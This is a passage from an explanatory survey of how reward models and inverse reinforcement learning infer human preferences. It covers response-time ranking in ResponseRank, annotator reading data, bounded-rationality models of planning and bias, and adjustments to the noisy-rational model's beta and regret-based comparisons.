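$$\frac{e^{s_{\text{fast}}}}{e^{s_{\text{fast}}}+e^{s_{\text{slow}}}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_{\text{slow}}}}{e^{s_{\text{slow}}}+1}$$

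The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison that has a reward difference of zero and always comes last. If the reward differences are 1.7 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the expression equals 0.42. Swapping them reduces it to 0.17. Bradley-Terry gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.53 in both cases, so it does not distinguish between the two assignments.

When a group contains only one answer, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer can include comparisons without recorded times. The method also solves two problems from the simulations, because adding half a second to all of one person's response times, or doubling them, doesn't change their order.

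### Simulated annotators

*ResponseRank* first tested the method on 50 simulated comparisons at a time. The researchers split them among five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a random number, as if some annotators were much slower than others. Depending on the simulation, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The table shows how often each method predicted new choices correctly when it had all 50 comparisons:

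| How the researchers simulated choices and times | Bradley-Terry | Ranked within groups | Ranked across all groups | Ranked by shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, separate noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion process | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

The method helped least in the drift-diffusion simulation, where the response times were noisiest. The last two columns show that using poor response-time data can be worse than ignoring response times. Ranking a fast person's answers against a slow person's had this effect, and random rankings made the model even worse.

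### Real annotators

The second test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of answers from language models. Each of its 10,461 pairs has four judgments and a record of how long each annotator spent. The researchers removed pairs with very long answers and set aside 2,000 of the rest for testing. They then drew one of the four judgments at random for each remaining pair and trained a reward model on the drawn judgments, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as its base. They repeated this 30 times.

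They also measured each reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answers from outside MultiPref:

| What determined the ranking | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the annotator, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random, and both were about five points worse than Bradley-Terry. On held-out MultiPref pairs, ranking by response time scored 72.4%, random ranking 72.2% and Bradley-Terry 70.9%, so the gain over Bradley-Terry probably came from the training method rather than from information in the times. Bradley-Terry scored 74.2% when trained for two passes through the data instead of three.

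Ranking the same MultiPref comparisons by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3 points and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, so the method can clearly make use of a good measure of preference strength. Giving Bradley-Terry the agreement scores as target probabilities produced no significant improvement.

Measuring agreement, however, requires paying four people to judge each pair. Agreement is also different from how strongly each person prefers an answer. All four might slightly prefer the same answer, or they might split two against two with strong preferences on both sides.

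*ResponseRank* suggests that MultiPref's long form obscured the link between response time and preference. The recorded time also included the time annotators spent rating how strong their preference was, comparing the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justifying their judgments.

That is plausible, but the response times also partly reflected text length. Within one annotator's judgments, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement. With a correlation of −0.08, the faster of two answers would come from the pair with more agreement only about 53% of the time. Longer texts tended to produce slower answers and slightly less agreement, so part of the apparent link between time and agreement was due to length. Comparing texts of similar length weakened that correlation to −0.05.

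### What annotators do while they read

A newer dataset, PreferRead, records more of what happens during that time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot answers and collected three judgments for each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the software could log which words they read, in what order and for how long.

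Pairs of annotators read answers more slowly when they disagreed about them (338 milliseconds per word) than when they agreed (315). The diffusion model predicts a difference in this direction if disagreement means the answers are close in value. The measure is time per word, so the difference can't simply be due to longer answers.

But the difference is small. With about 3,000 pairs of annotators, the reported test result corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05, about the same as in MultiPref after controlling for length. The two answers in a pair together averaged 272 words, so the slower pace adds about six seconds to a reading time of roughly a minute and a half. An answer one standard deviation longer, or about 84 words, would add about 27 seconds. MultiPref's long form may therefore not be the only reason for its weak result.

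In 54% of trials, the reading paths show annotators going back to a section they had left, most often the answer they eventually chose. Annotators who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed more often moved back and forth between the two answers. Both take extra time, so total time alone can't show whether a delay came from a final check or from indecision.

People also skipped words, mostly near the end of an answer. On average they skipped 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. A quick decision might be reasonable if the first paragraph is terrible, but the annotator might also have never reached a dangerous mistake in the last paragraph, and so missed a large difference in value between the answers.

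de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast answers as potentially low in quality. The response-time methods treat the same answers as signs of strong preferences. Both interpretations can be right for different annotators, and *ResponseRank* mentions fast, careless people as one possible reason why ranking everyone's MultiPref times together did worse than a random order on held-out pairs.

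In PreferRead, readers move a mouse to uncover words, which is slower and less natural than ordinary reading. De Langis and colleagues leave the use of reading data in reward models to future work. Still, PreferRead separates reading from the final choice, which MultiPref's total times can't do.

### Why a slow answer may not mean a weak preference

Extra questions can reverse the expected relationship, in which stronger preferences take less time. An annotator might have three good reasons to give when one answer is much better, but little to say about a close pair. If the recorded time includes writing the justification, the stronger preference takes longer.

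Distraction causes the largest errors in methods that average response times. Suppose someone answers the same question ten times, taking one second each time except the last, when the phone rings and they take 61 seconds. The average rises from one second to seven, so dividing the average choice by the average time shrinks the estimated preference to a seventh of its size. A method that uses only the order of the response times would misplace one answer and leave the order of the other nine unchanged.

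Ranking each annotator's response times separately removes differences in personal speed, but only if that person's habits stay the same. Practice, boredom, tiredness and pay can change how quickly people work. Someone who reads the first 20 pairs carefully and rushes through the last 20 would seem to have much stronger preferences at the end of the session. A developer could compare times only within short stretches of work, but each stretch would contain fewer comparisons to rank.

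Some comparisons are slow because they are hard, even though the difference in value is large. A mathematician comparing two ten-page proofs may take an hour to find a fatal mistake on page eight of one, and then very strongly prefer the other. *ResponseRank* also cites evidence that people can deliberate for longer over conflicting options that they value highly. A slow choice between two job offers may reflect strong feelings about both rather than indifference.

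People may also change their speed once it has consequences. *ResponseRank* cites bargaining research in which people could use their response times to influence what others believed about them. If annotators learned that fast votes count for more, those who wanted more influence could click sooner.

### A clearer test for chatbot feedback

*ResponseRank* recommends datasets with simpler procedures, such as forced choices between two options with immediate feedback. An experiment could randomly assign annotators either to choose and move on, or to choose and then complete a form like MultiPref's. Recording when annotators choose and when they finish the form would show how much the extra questions matter. If times were still uninformative in the first group, the form would be a poor explanation for the MultiPref result.

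Separating reading from deciding is harder. An experimenter could hide the choice button until people have read both answers, then time only what follows. But the skipped endings in PreferRead suggest that many people decide while they are still reading, so the remaining time might measure little more than how quickly they find the button. Recording reading times for each part of the text would capture more of the decision but make the task less natural.

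The experiment would also need a better measure of individual preference strength than agreement among different people. Researchers could show each annotator some of the same pairs on other days, with the answers in a different order, and count how often the choice stays the same. They could check whether each annotator's fast choices are more stable than their slow ones, after controlling for text length and when in the session each choice was made. Comparing a reward model trained on the real response times with one trained on times shuffled within each annotator would show whether the times add useful information.

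## Inferring goals from sequences of actions

A person giving a demonstration first has to find a good course of action, unlike someone comparing two chatbot answers, who has both in front of them. People usually stop this search before considering every possibility. The usual noisy-rational model leaves out the search and treats the person as if they had worked out all the consequences and then made occasional mistakes when acting.

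### The restaurant the tourist never considered

Suppose a tourist leaves a hotel to find lunch. A sandwich bar is two blocks west and a noodle restaurant is four blocks east. Sandwiches are worth 4 units to the tourist, and an observer thinks noodles are equally likely to be worth 6 or 2. The length of the walk doesn't matter to the tourist. The tourist goes to the sandwich bar three days in a row.

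With β = 1, someone who preferred noodles would choose the sandwich bar only 12% of the time, and someone who preferred sandwiches would choose it 88% of the time. After three lunches there, a noisy-rational observer is almost certain that the tourist prefers sandwiches. But the tourist plans only three blocks ahead and has never considered the noodle restaurant. On the fourth day, the tourist starts two blocks from both places and chooses noodles.

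| Observer's model of the tourist | Probability that noodles are preferred, after three lunches | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Considers everything, with noise | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Plans three blocks ahead, with noise | 50% | 88% |
| Either of these, equally likely at first | 37% | 81% |

The noisy-rational observer dismisses the fourth lunch as a mistake. An observer who knows the planning limit learns nothing from the first three lunches about how much the tourist likes noodles, because the tourist would have gone west either way. The third observer doesn't know the limit but infers it along with the preference, and ends up 92% sure that the tourist plans only three blocks ahead.

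A dislike of walking would also explain the four lunches. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, avoid this ambiguity with an example of two mazes. The better goal is equally far away in both, but the route to it is harder to find in one, and in that maze the agent settles for the worse goal. A dislike of walking can't explain that difference, and an assistant who understood it could help by giving a hint at the first turn.

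### Many versions of the same route

Even when people consider every route, the noisy-rational formula has trouble with near-copies, as it did with the two ways round the rug. *LESS is More* corrects for them by dividing each route's weight by its total similarity to all the available routes:

$$P(\text{route } i) \propto \frac{\exp(\text{reward}_i)}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

The similarity *s<sub>ij</sub>* is highest when two routes have the same features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls toward zero as they differ more. If one route passes to the left of an obstacle, three near-identical routes pass to the right, and all four are equally good, the plain formula gives the left route a probability of 25%. The correction divides the weight of each right-hand route by three, which raises the left route's probability to 50%.

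The paper tests this by having people choose routes on a simple grid. In the group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, the plain formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The second group also favored one of the three right-hand routes, which neither formula predicts.

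Near-copies also affect inferred values. A demonstration with many near-copies gets a low probability under the plain formula whatever the person wanted, so the learner infers too little from it and too much from a demonstration with few. In simulations comparing the plain and corrected formulas, whichever of the two formulas the simulated people followed was better at recovering the true reward function.

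In a further test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep the mug away from a laptop. The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers measured how much the inferred rewards changed when they compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative routes. In the laptop task, the correction made the results more consistent when the samples contained up to 100 routes, but made no difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the plain formula gave more consistent results. That may only mean that a few unusual demonstrations dominated every estimate, which would make the estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate.

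### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two systematic causes of error, false beliefs and present bias, into the model of the person. Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that are close in time.

In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, passes a donut shop and goes in. To see how present bias could cause this, suppose that a donut gives her 10 units on arrival and −8 one step later, while the cafe gives 4 on arrival and 8 one step later. Alice divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it:

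| Where Alice is | Donut shop | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (3 steps from the shop, 5 from the cafe) | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.8 |
| At the shop (2 steps from the cafe) | 10 − 8/2 = 6.0 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.3 |

She therefore heads for the cafe but ends up eating donuts. Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive planner because she expects her future self to value the options as she does now. Beth, a sophisticated planner, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. With the numbers above and a detour of two extra steps, the cafe would still be worth 1.4 to her at the start, compared with 0.9 for the donuts she would otherwise eat.

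An observer who knows about present bias must still decide how the person expects to behave in the future. Skalse and Abate point out that any non-exponential discounting can produce preferences that are inconsistent over time, so there are several reasonable ways to define what someone who discounts this way would do.

Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planning styles, and give more weight to those that better predict the observed route. Alice's route suggests that either her choices are very noisy or she plans naively. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to have walked past the donut shop. If Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know it had closed.

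In one example, an agent makes three trips. It eats donuts on the first and last, and on the second it takes Beth's longer route to the cafe. The model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without present bias infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the second trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. A majority that small could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests that many people don't simply count visits.

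In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent choose the cafe twice, then rated temptation as the best explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's. Other people without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, such as liking the second donut shop better than the first. The model also ranked these explanations above present bias.

The participants explained the path of a made-up agent on a map, and the researchers did not record what the participants ate themselves. Agreement with the model therefore shows that the model and the participants interpret behavior in similar ways, but the participants could still be wrong about why real people stop for donuts. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the need for a better standard than human judgment.

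### Planning a little and then replanning

In the tourist example, the planning limit is fixed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan for a while, act, and then plan again:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which limits how many situations they can consider. Medium budgets are the most likely.
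2. They search mainly in directions that seem promising, and stop when the budget runs out.
3. They follow the partial plan to its end, or until something unexpected happens, and then start again with a new budget.

People's actions can reveal their goals even when their plans fail. In one puzzle, a player has to unlock doors to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. A short-sighted player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem instead of collecting two other keys first. They never get the gem, but their route still shows that they wanted it.

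The software infers the goal by keeping a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the player moves, it extends the plans and drops the guesses that fit the moves badly. Unlike the usual noisy-rational method, it doesn't have to calculate the best way of reaching every possible goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated routes. Some were optimal, and the rest came from agents that followed the replanning model. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first, after a quarter and then after three quarters of the route. The last column is for a noisy-rational method that received the routes in advance, which would be impossible in practice, so that it could concentrate its calculations on the relevant situations:

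| Task | Possible goals | Replanning model | Noisy-rational | Noisy-rational, given the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

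The ordinary noisy-rational method did no better than guessing on two tasks, mostly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When it was given the routes in advance, it was more accurate than the replanning model by the three-quarter mark on every task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the replanning model makes inference feasible in large problems and often identifies the goal earlier. It is much weaker evidence that noisy rationality is the wrong account of the behavior, even though many of the agents followed the replanning model exactly.

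The replanning model agreed with human onlookers better than the noisy-rational method did. Eight people guessed the goals behind ten routes as they unfolded, and their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the replanning model's probabilities, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational method. The difference was clear when an agent turned back to get a key it had passed. Both people's guesses and the replanning model's probabilities then shifted toward a different gem, while the noisy-rational method treated turning back as a fairly ordinary mistake.

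### Inferring how far people plan

Jacob and colleagues make the amount of planning something to estimate. They call it an inference budget, and it could be the number of moves someone looks ahead in a maze or in chess. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets *b*:

$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_b P(b)\; P(\text{action} \mid \text{reward}, b)$$

Like the third observer of the tourist, the software adjusts the rewards and the distribution of budgets together until they predict the observed actions as well as possible. A single run of the search with the longest budget also gives the predictions for all the shorter ones, because searching 20 moves ahead includes searching five moves ahead.

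Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes. Each maze had five exits with different rewards, and the agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model. It also recovered each agent's budget almost perfectly, while the noisy-rational model gave all five agents similar values of β.

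The budget model predicted the moves best, as expected, since the agents followed it. More surprisingly, it still got over half the moves wrong. Jacob and colleagues attribute these mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards, though the agents' randomness must account for some of them. If they are right, a learner can infer almost exactly how far someone plans and still have a poor estimate of what that person wants.

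### Tests on people's own actions

Games are useful for testing these models on people because the player's goal is often known from the rules. In Wikispeedia, players must get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that people in such situations plan with familiar routines instead of single actions. Someone crossing a city may consider walking or taking a taxi, but not borrowing a friend's bicycle. If they take the taxi, an observer who assumes they considered the bicycle might conclude that they strongly prefer taxis.

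Cundy and Filan's model assumes that players know how to reach some well-known pages, such as "United States", and fits best with about 150 of them. Given the first part of a player's path, the model had to distinguish the real target from another page the same number of clicks away. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a noisy-rational model without routines and 50% for guessing. An earlier method with hand-designed features, many based on the text of the articles, did better than both models. Cundy and Filan excluded all games in which the player used the back button, which are probably the games where planning most often went wrong.

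Jacob and colleagues used records of two other games. In the first, a speaker sees three colors and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if one of the others is a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning about the other player. In the second game, chess, it is the amount of search before a move. The table compares the budget model with its closest rival in each case:

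| What the models had to predict | How the researchers grouped the data | Rival model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color the speaker meant | By players' skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| The color the speaker meant | By difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| The next chess move | By player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| The next chess move | By opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| The next chess move | By time limit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

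In the color game, the budget model did no better than the noisy-rational model when the researchers grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. A model with no reasoning about the other player already got 83.3%, which left little for a better model of planning to explain. In chess, the researchers compared the budget model with a different model, which also searched ahead but varied how much the search relied on an initial assessment of each move. The budget model was ahead by about half a percentage point or less. Both chess models assumed that the players wanted to win, so neither had to infer their goals.

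The inferred budgets make sense. They were larger for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move, and the weakest players of the color game seemed to choose descriptions without considering how the listener might misread them. Someone designing a chess tutor could use these estimates even though they hardly improved the predictions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their replanning model on 30 routes from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through a route, the model ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem puzzles and 73% of the block puzzles. The model can therefore often infer goals from real players' actions, but without results from a noisy-rational model on the same routes, we can't tell whether it is better.

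### When mistakes are informative

A person's true reward function is rarely on record outside games, and people usually have several biases at once. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore used simulated people to study what different biases do to inference. A perfectly rational planner calculates the value of each situation from the situations that could follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

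The planner picks the action with the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted future value. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this rule at a time. Making the choice noisy models a noisily rational person, and distorting the probabilities models an optimist or someone with an illusion of control. Other changes model short-sighted people, people who exaggerate losses, and people who care only about the best moment of an experience.

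They then gave the learner the correct model of each simulated person and measured how much probability it put on the true reward function, out of 64 possibilities. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, at least one setting made the person's behavior reveal more than perfectly rational behavior did. Strong optimism was the most informative. However, many other settings of the biases made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

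For example, a rational driver merges into the next lane and stays there whether or not they enjoy speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they enjoy speed and stays in the lane otherwise. An observer can therefore infer whether a driver enjoys speed only from the short-sighted driver's behavior.

Noise can help for a similar reason. If someone always chooses A over B, an observer can infer only that A is better for them. But if they occasionally choose B by mistake, an observer who knows β can also infer how much better A is from how often they do so.

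The benefits disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as noisy-rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial beliefs. They measured this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. In the tourist example, log loss rises from 0.69, when the observer gives noodles a 50% chance of being preferred, to 6.0 after three lunches. More observations of the same kind would increase it further.

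Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that used the noisy-rational model. This is encouraging, since nobody will know the exact strength of a real person's bias. But the simulated people had only one bias each, and the learner knew which one it was.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner might infer a person's bias from behavior instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal of this with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. Software that wrongly assumed present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

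No method can separate a person's values from their planning without some assumptions. Shah and colleagues tried two methods, both of which assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also needs some tasks with known rewards. A neural network learns from these tasks how the person turns rewards into actions. The researchers then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards in the other tasks until it reproduces the person's behavior there. The second method uses no known rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal.

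They tested both on simulated agents moving around a grid, including naive, sophisticated, overconfident, underconfident and short-sighted planners. Learning the bias sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies worsened the estimates much more than learning the bias improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person usually did better.

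Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so approximation errors may be much smaller now. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is a more lasting problem. If someone is overconfident about writing deadlines but realistic about train times, a bias learned from one would distort the values inferred from the other. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers one version, in which a few interpretable numbers describe a person's biased beliefs and limited effort.

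### Attention and tasks that expose planning limits

Recent work has focused on estimating people's cognitive limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring what someone tends to notice from how they act. If a driver passes too close to a cyclist, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could attribute this to indifference about the cyclist's safety, when the driver might not have seen the cyclist. Banerjee and colleagues show that the two methods give systematically different answers. They apply their method to real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers whose attention they estimate are trained software agents.

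Some tasks can't reveal a planning limit. When both restaurants were two blocks away, the tourist's choice was evidence about their taste for noodles but not about how far ahead they planned. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for tasks that expose such limits. They use a game in which a player pays to uncover hidden rewards on a branching tree and then picks a path through it. The simulated players planned one, two or three levels ahead.

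In a tree with two levels, the observer identified the planning depth 33% of the time, no better than guessing. This rose to 60% with three levels and 72% with six. Shallower trees often gave more information per click, so the best tree depends on how much of a player's time the researcher can use. When Dubey and colleagues also had to infer the players' memory limits, their method correctly ranked four trees by how informative they were, but ranking them by size also gave the correct order.

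A developer could use a game like this to measure someone's planning depth before inferring their values from other behavior. Because the game's rewards are known, the developer wouldn't have to infer both at once. But the measurement would help only if the person plans about as far ahead in daily life as in the game, and Dubey and colleagues haven't yet tested people.

### People who are still learning what they like

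All of these models assume the person already knows what they want. Someone new to films may watch dramas, comedies and horror before discovering that they like thrillers most. An algorithm that treats those early choices as evidence of settled preferences will recommend too many dramas.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer could infer from such a person. They first assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then eventually predict the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that option is than the others. Someone who watches only thrillers might love them and hate everything else, or might like all genres equally, and an observer could never tell which from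 their choices alone.

The observer can learn more if the person's choices gradually come to follow the noisy-rational formula. The observer can then count how often the person chooses each genre and apply the formula in reverse. Early, exploratory choices distort these counts, but their influence fades. For example, if the errors in the person's own estimates add up to no more than √*t* after *t* choices, they average at most 0.1 over the first 100 choices and 0.01 over the first 10,000.

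These results are theorems that assume the person eventually learns the exact reward of every option, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognize is unrealistic for people with limited abilities. Even if it holds, estimates can remain poor for options the person rarely chooses. If someone watches one horror film in a thousand, one extra horror film doubles the count and raises the inferred reward of horror by 0.69 at β = 1.

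## Repairs that keep the noisy-rational model

Models of planning, attention and learning take a lot of work to build, so they need to outperform easier alternatives. A developer can instead keep the noisy-rational formula and change the noise level, the assumption about what people are judging, or the task people do.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Demonstrations are often harder to give than comparisons, so they probably contain more mistakes. Software that sets β to 1 for both ignores this difference. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway along its route. They first tell the person which rewards to pursue, collect some feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most likely. They then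 use that β to infer rewards they don't know.

Suppose someone with slippery controls twice steers a robot over red tiles, then compares recorded routes and picks one that avoids them. The software initially assigns equal probability to the red route being one unit better or one unit worse. If β is 1 throughout, the log odds that the person likes red are 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a probability of 73%. If calibration gives a β of 0.2 for steering and 2 for comparisons, the log odds are 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.6, and the probability falls to 17%.

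In simulations, assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming one too low. With β = 5, a single mistaken choice would make the software 99% sure that the worse option is better. With unlimited data, a wrong β would only rescale the rewards, but the software had just five answers.

A fitted β also helped with some systematic biases. When simulated people were both short-sighted and fixated on the best moments of an experience, an agent trained with β = 1 missed 37% of the achievable improvement over random behavior. Fitting β reduced this to 11%, and using a correct model of the biases reduced it to 5%. Fitting β didn't help for optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the rewards, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't carry over well.

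Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, whose controls they had made slippery. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the software could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is very small, but the repair takes little effort and the result is what one would expect. The main practical difficulty is calibration, because people have to pursue rewards assigned by someone else.

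Calibration might even help with Xing's medical answers, where few raters check the dose. A developer could plant answers with known errors, measure how often raters catch them, and use a lower β for medical questions. But this would work only if the errors in all medical answers were about equally hard to see. And no positive β can reverse a ranking, so if most raters prefer the dangerous answer because it reads better, the software will also rank it higher.

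### Lowering β for suspicious answers

In a famous problem, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate the probability *D* that a person's choice reflects a bias like this one, and then sets

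$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold θ determines which choices count as suspicious, and *k* determines how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and *k* = 30. With these values, β is 0.95 for a choice with *D* = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with *D* = 0.5, so the method gives suspicious choices almost no weight.

The researchers made the biased labels themselves. They took multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists had written to trigger biases, and kept one correct and one biased option for each. They usually gave each question three labels that preferred the biased option and one that preferred the correct option. With β = 1 for all four labels, the biased option scores higher by the logarithm of 3 (1.10), and any other fixed β changes only the size of that gap. If the biased labels have *D* = 0.5 and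 the correct one has *D* = 0.3, the correct option scores higher by 2.6.

The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a language model, and tested that model on 2,900 new questions:

| Correct labels : biased labels | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
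| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, the language model got 42.4% right. The smaller dataset had 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. With three biased labels for each correct one, the model got 49.2% right using the variable β and about 10% using a fixed β.

The researchers also tried a β that depended on how likely the question was to trigger a bias, whichever option the person chose. This did no better than a fixed β, because it weakened correct labels as much as biased ones. The method works only if β depends on the choice itself, and then the formula no longer describes how people choose. In the example with a lead of 2.6, it would give the correct option a 92% chance of being chosen and the biased option a 47% chance, which add up to 139%. The method is therefore better understood as a way of weighting labels.

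The weights come from the judge's estimate of the right answer. On the small dataset, the judge was GPT-5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased option 98% of the time. On the large one, it was a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, which reached 82% only after the researchers checked it against 20 labeled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for the biases it got backwards. On the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the variable β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

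The researchers find it encouraging that poor judges didn't make the results worse. But the model with a fixed β was already wrong 98% of the time, so the results could hardly have got worse. A poor judge could do real harm to a dataset where most human labels are right. And a developer with a good judge could train on its verdicts instead, unless the human labels contain information about the answers that the verdicts lack.

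The method can correct errors that all go in the same direction, which a single β can't do. Weighting labels by agreement among annotators, which helped in *ResponseRank*, wouldn't correct them either, because people who share a bias agree with each other. But if the judge also misses the dangerous dose, the bad label keeps its full weight. There may be no right answer when comparing two birthday poems, and a judge that called one preference a bias would be overruling the rater's taste. The paper acknowledges this risk of paternalism but says it reinterprets people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found them to be less rational.

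### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

When people compare short clips of behavior, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they judge the decisions instead, by how much each clip reduces the best total the agent could still achieve. This reduction is the clip's regret. When chance plays no part, it is

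$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from that point on. For example, suppose a delivery van pays 1 for each move and gets 50 for its last move, onto the destination. It starts six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip it drives three moves toward the destination. In the other it drives three moves in the opposite direction and picks up three coins, each worth 1:

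| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Best total afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Away, collecting coins | 0 | 42 | 45 − (0 + 42) = 3 |

With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that 95% of people will prefer the coins, and the regret model predicts that 95% will prefer the direct route. If people do prefer the direct route, a learner using the summed-reward model may infer that they dislike coins.

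When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model compares each action's average outcome with that of the best available action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The paper also proves that unlimited comparisons by people who follow the regret model would determine which behavior is optimal. Comparisons based on summed rewards don't always do this. If every move earned 1 instead of costing 1, the total for each three-move clip would rise by 6, so comparisons between clips would stay the same, but the best plan would be to drive around forever. The proof for regret assumes that people can tell which decisions are best, which is often difficult.

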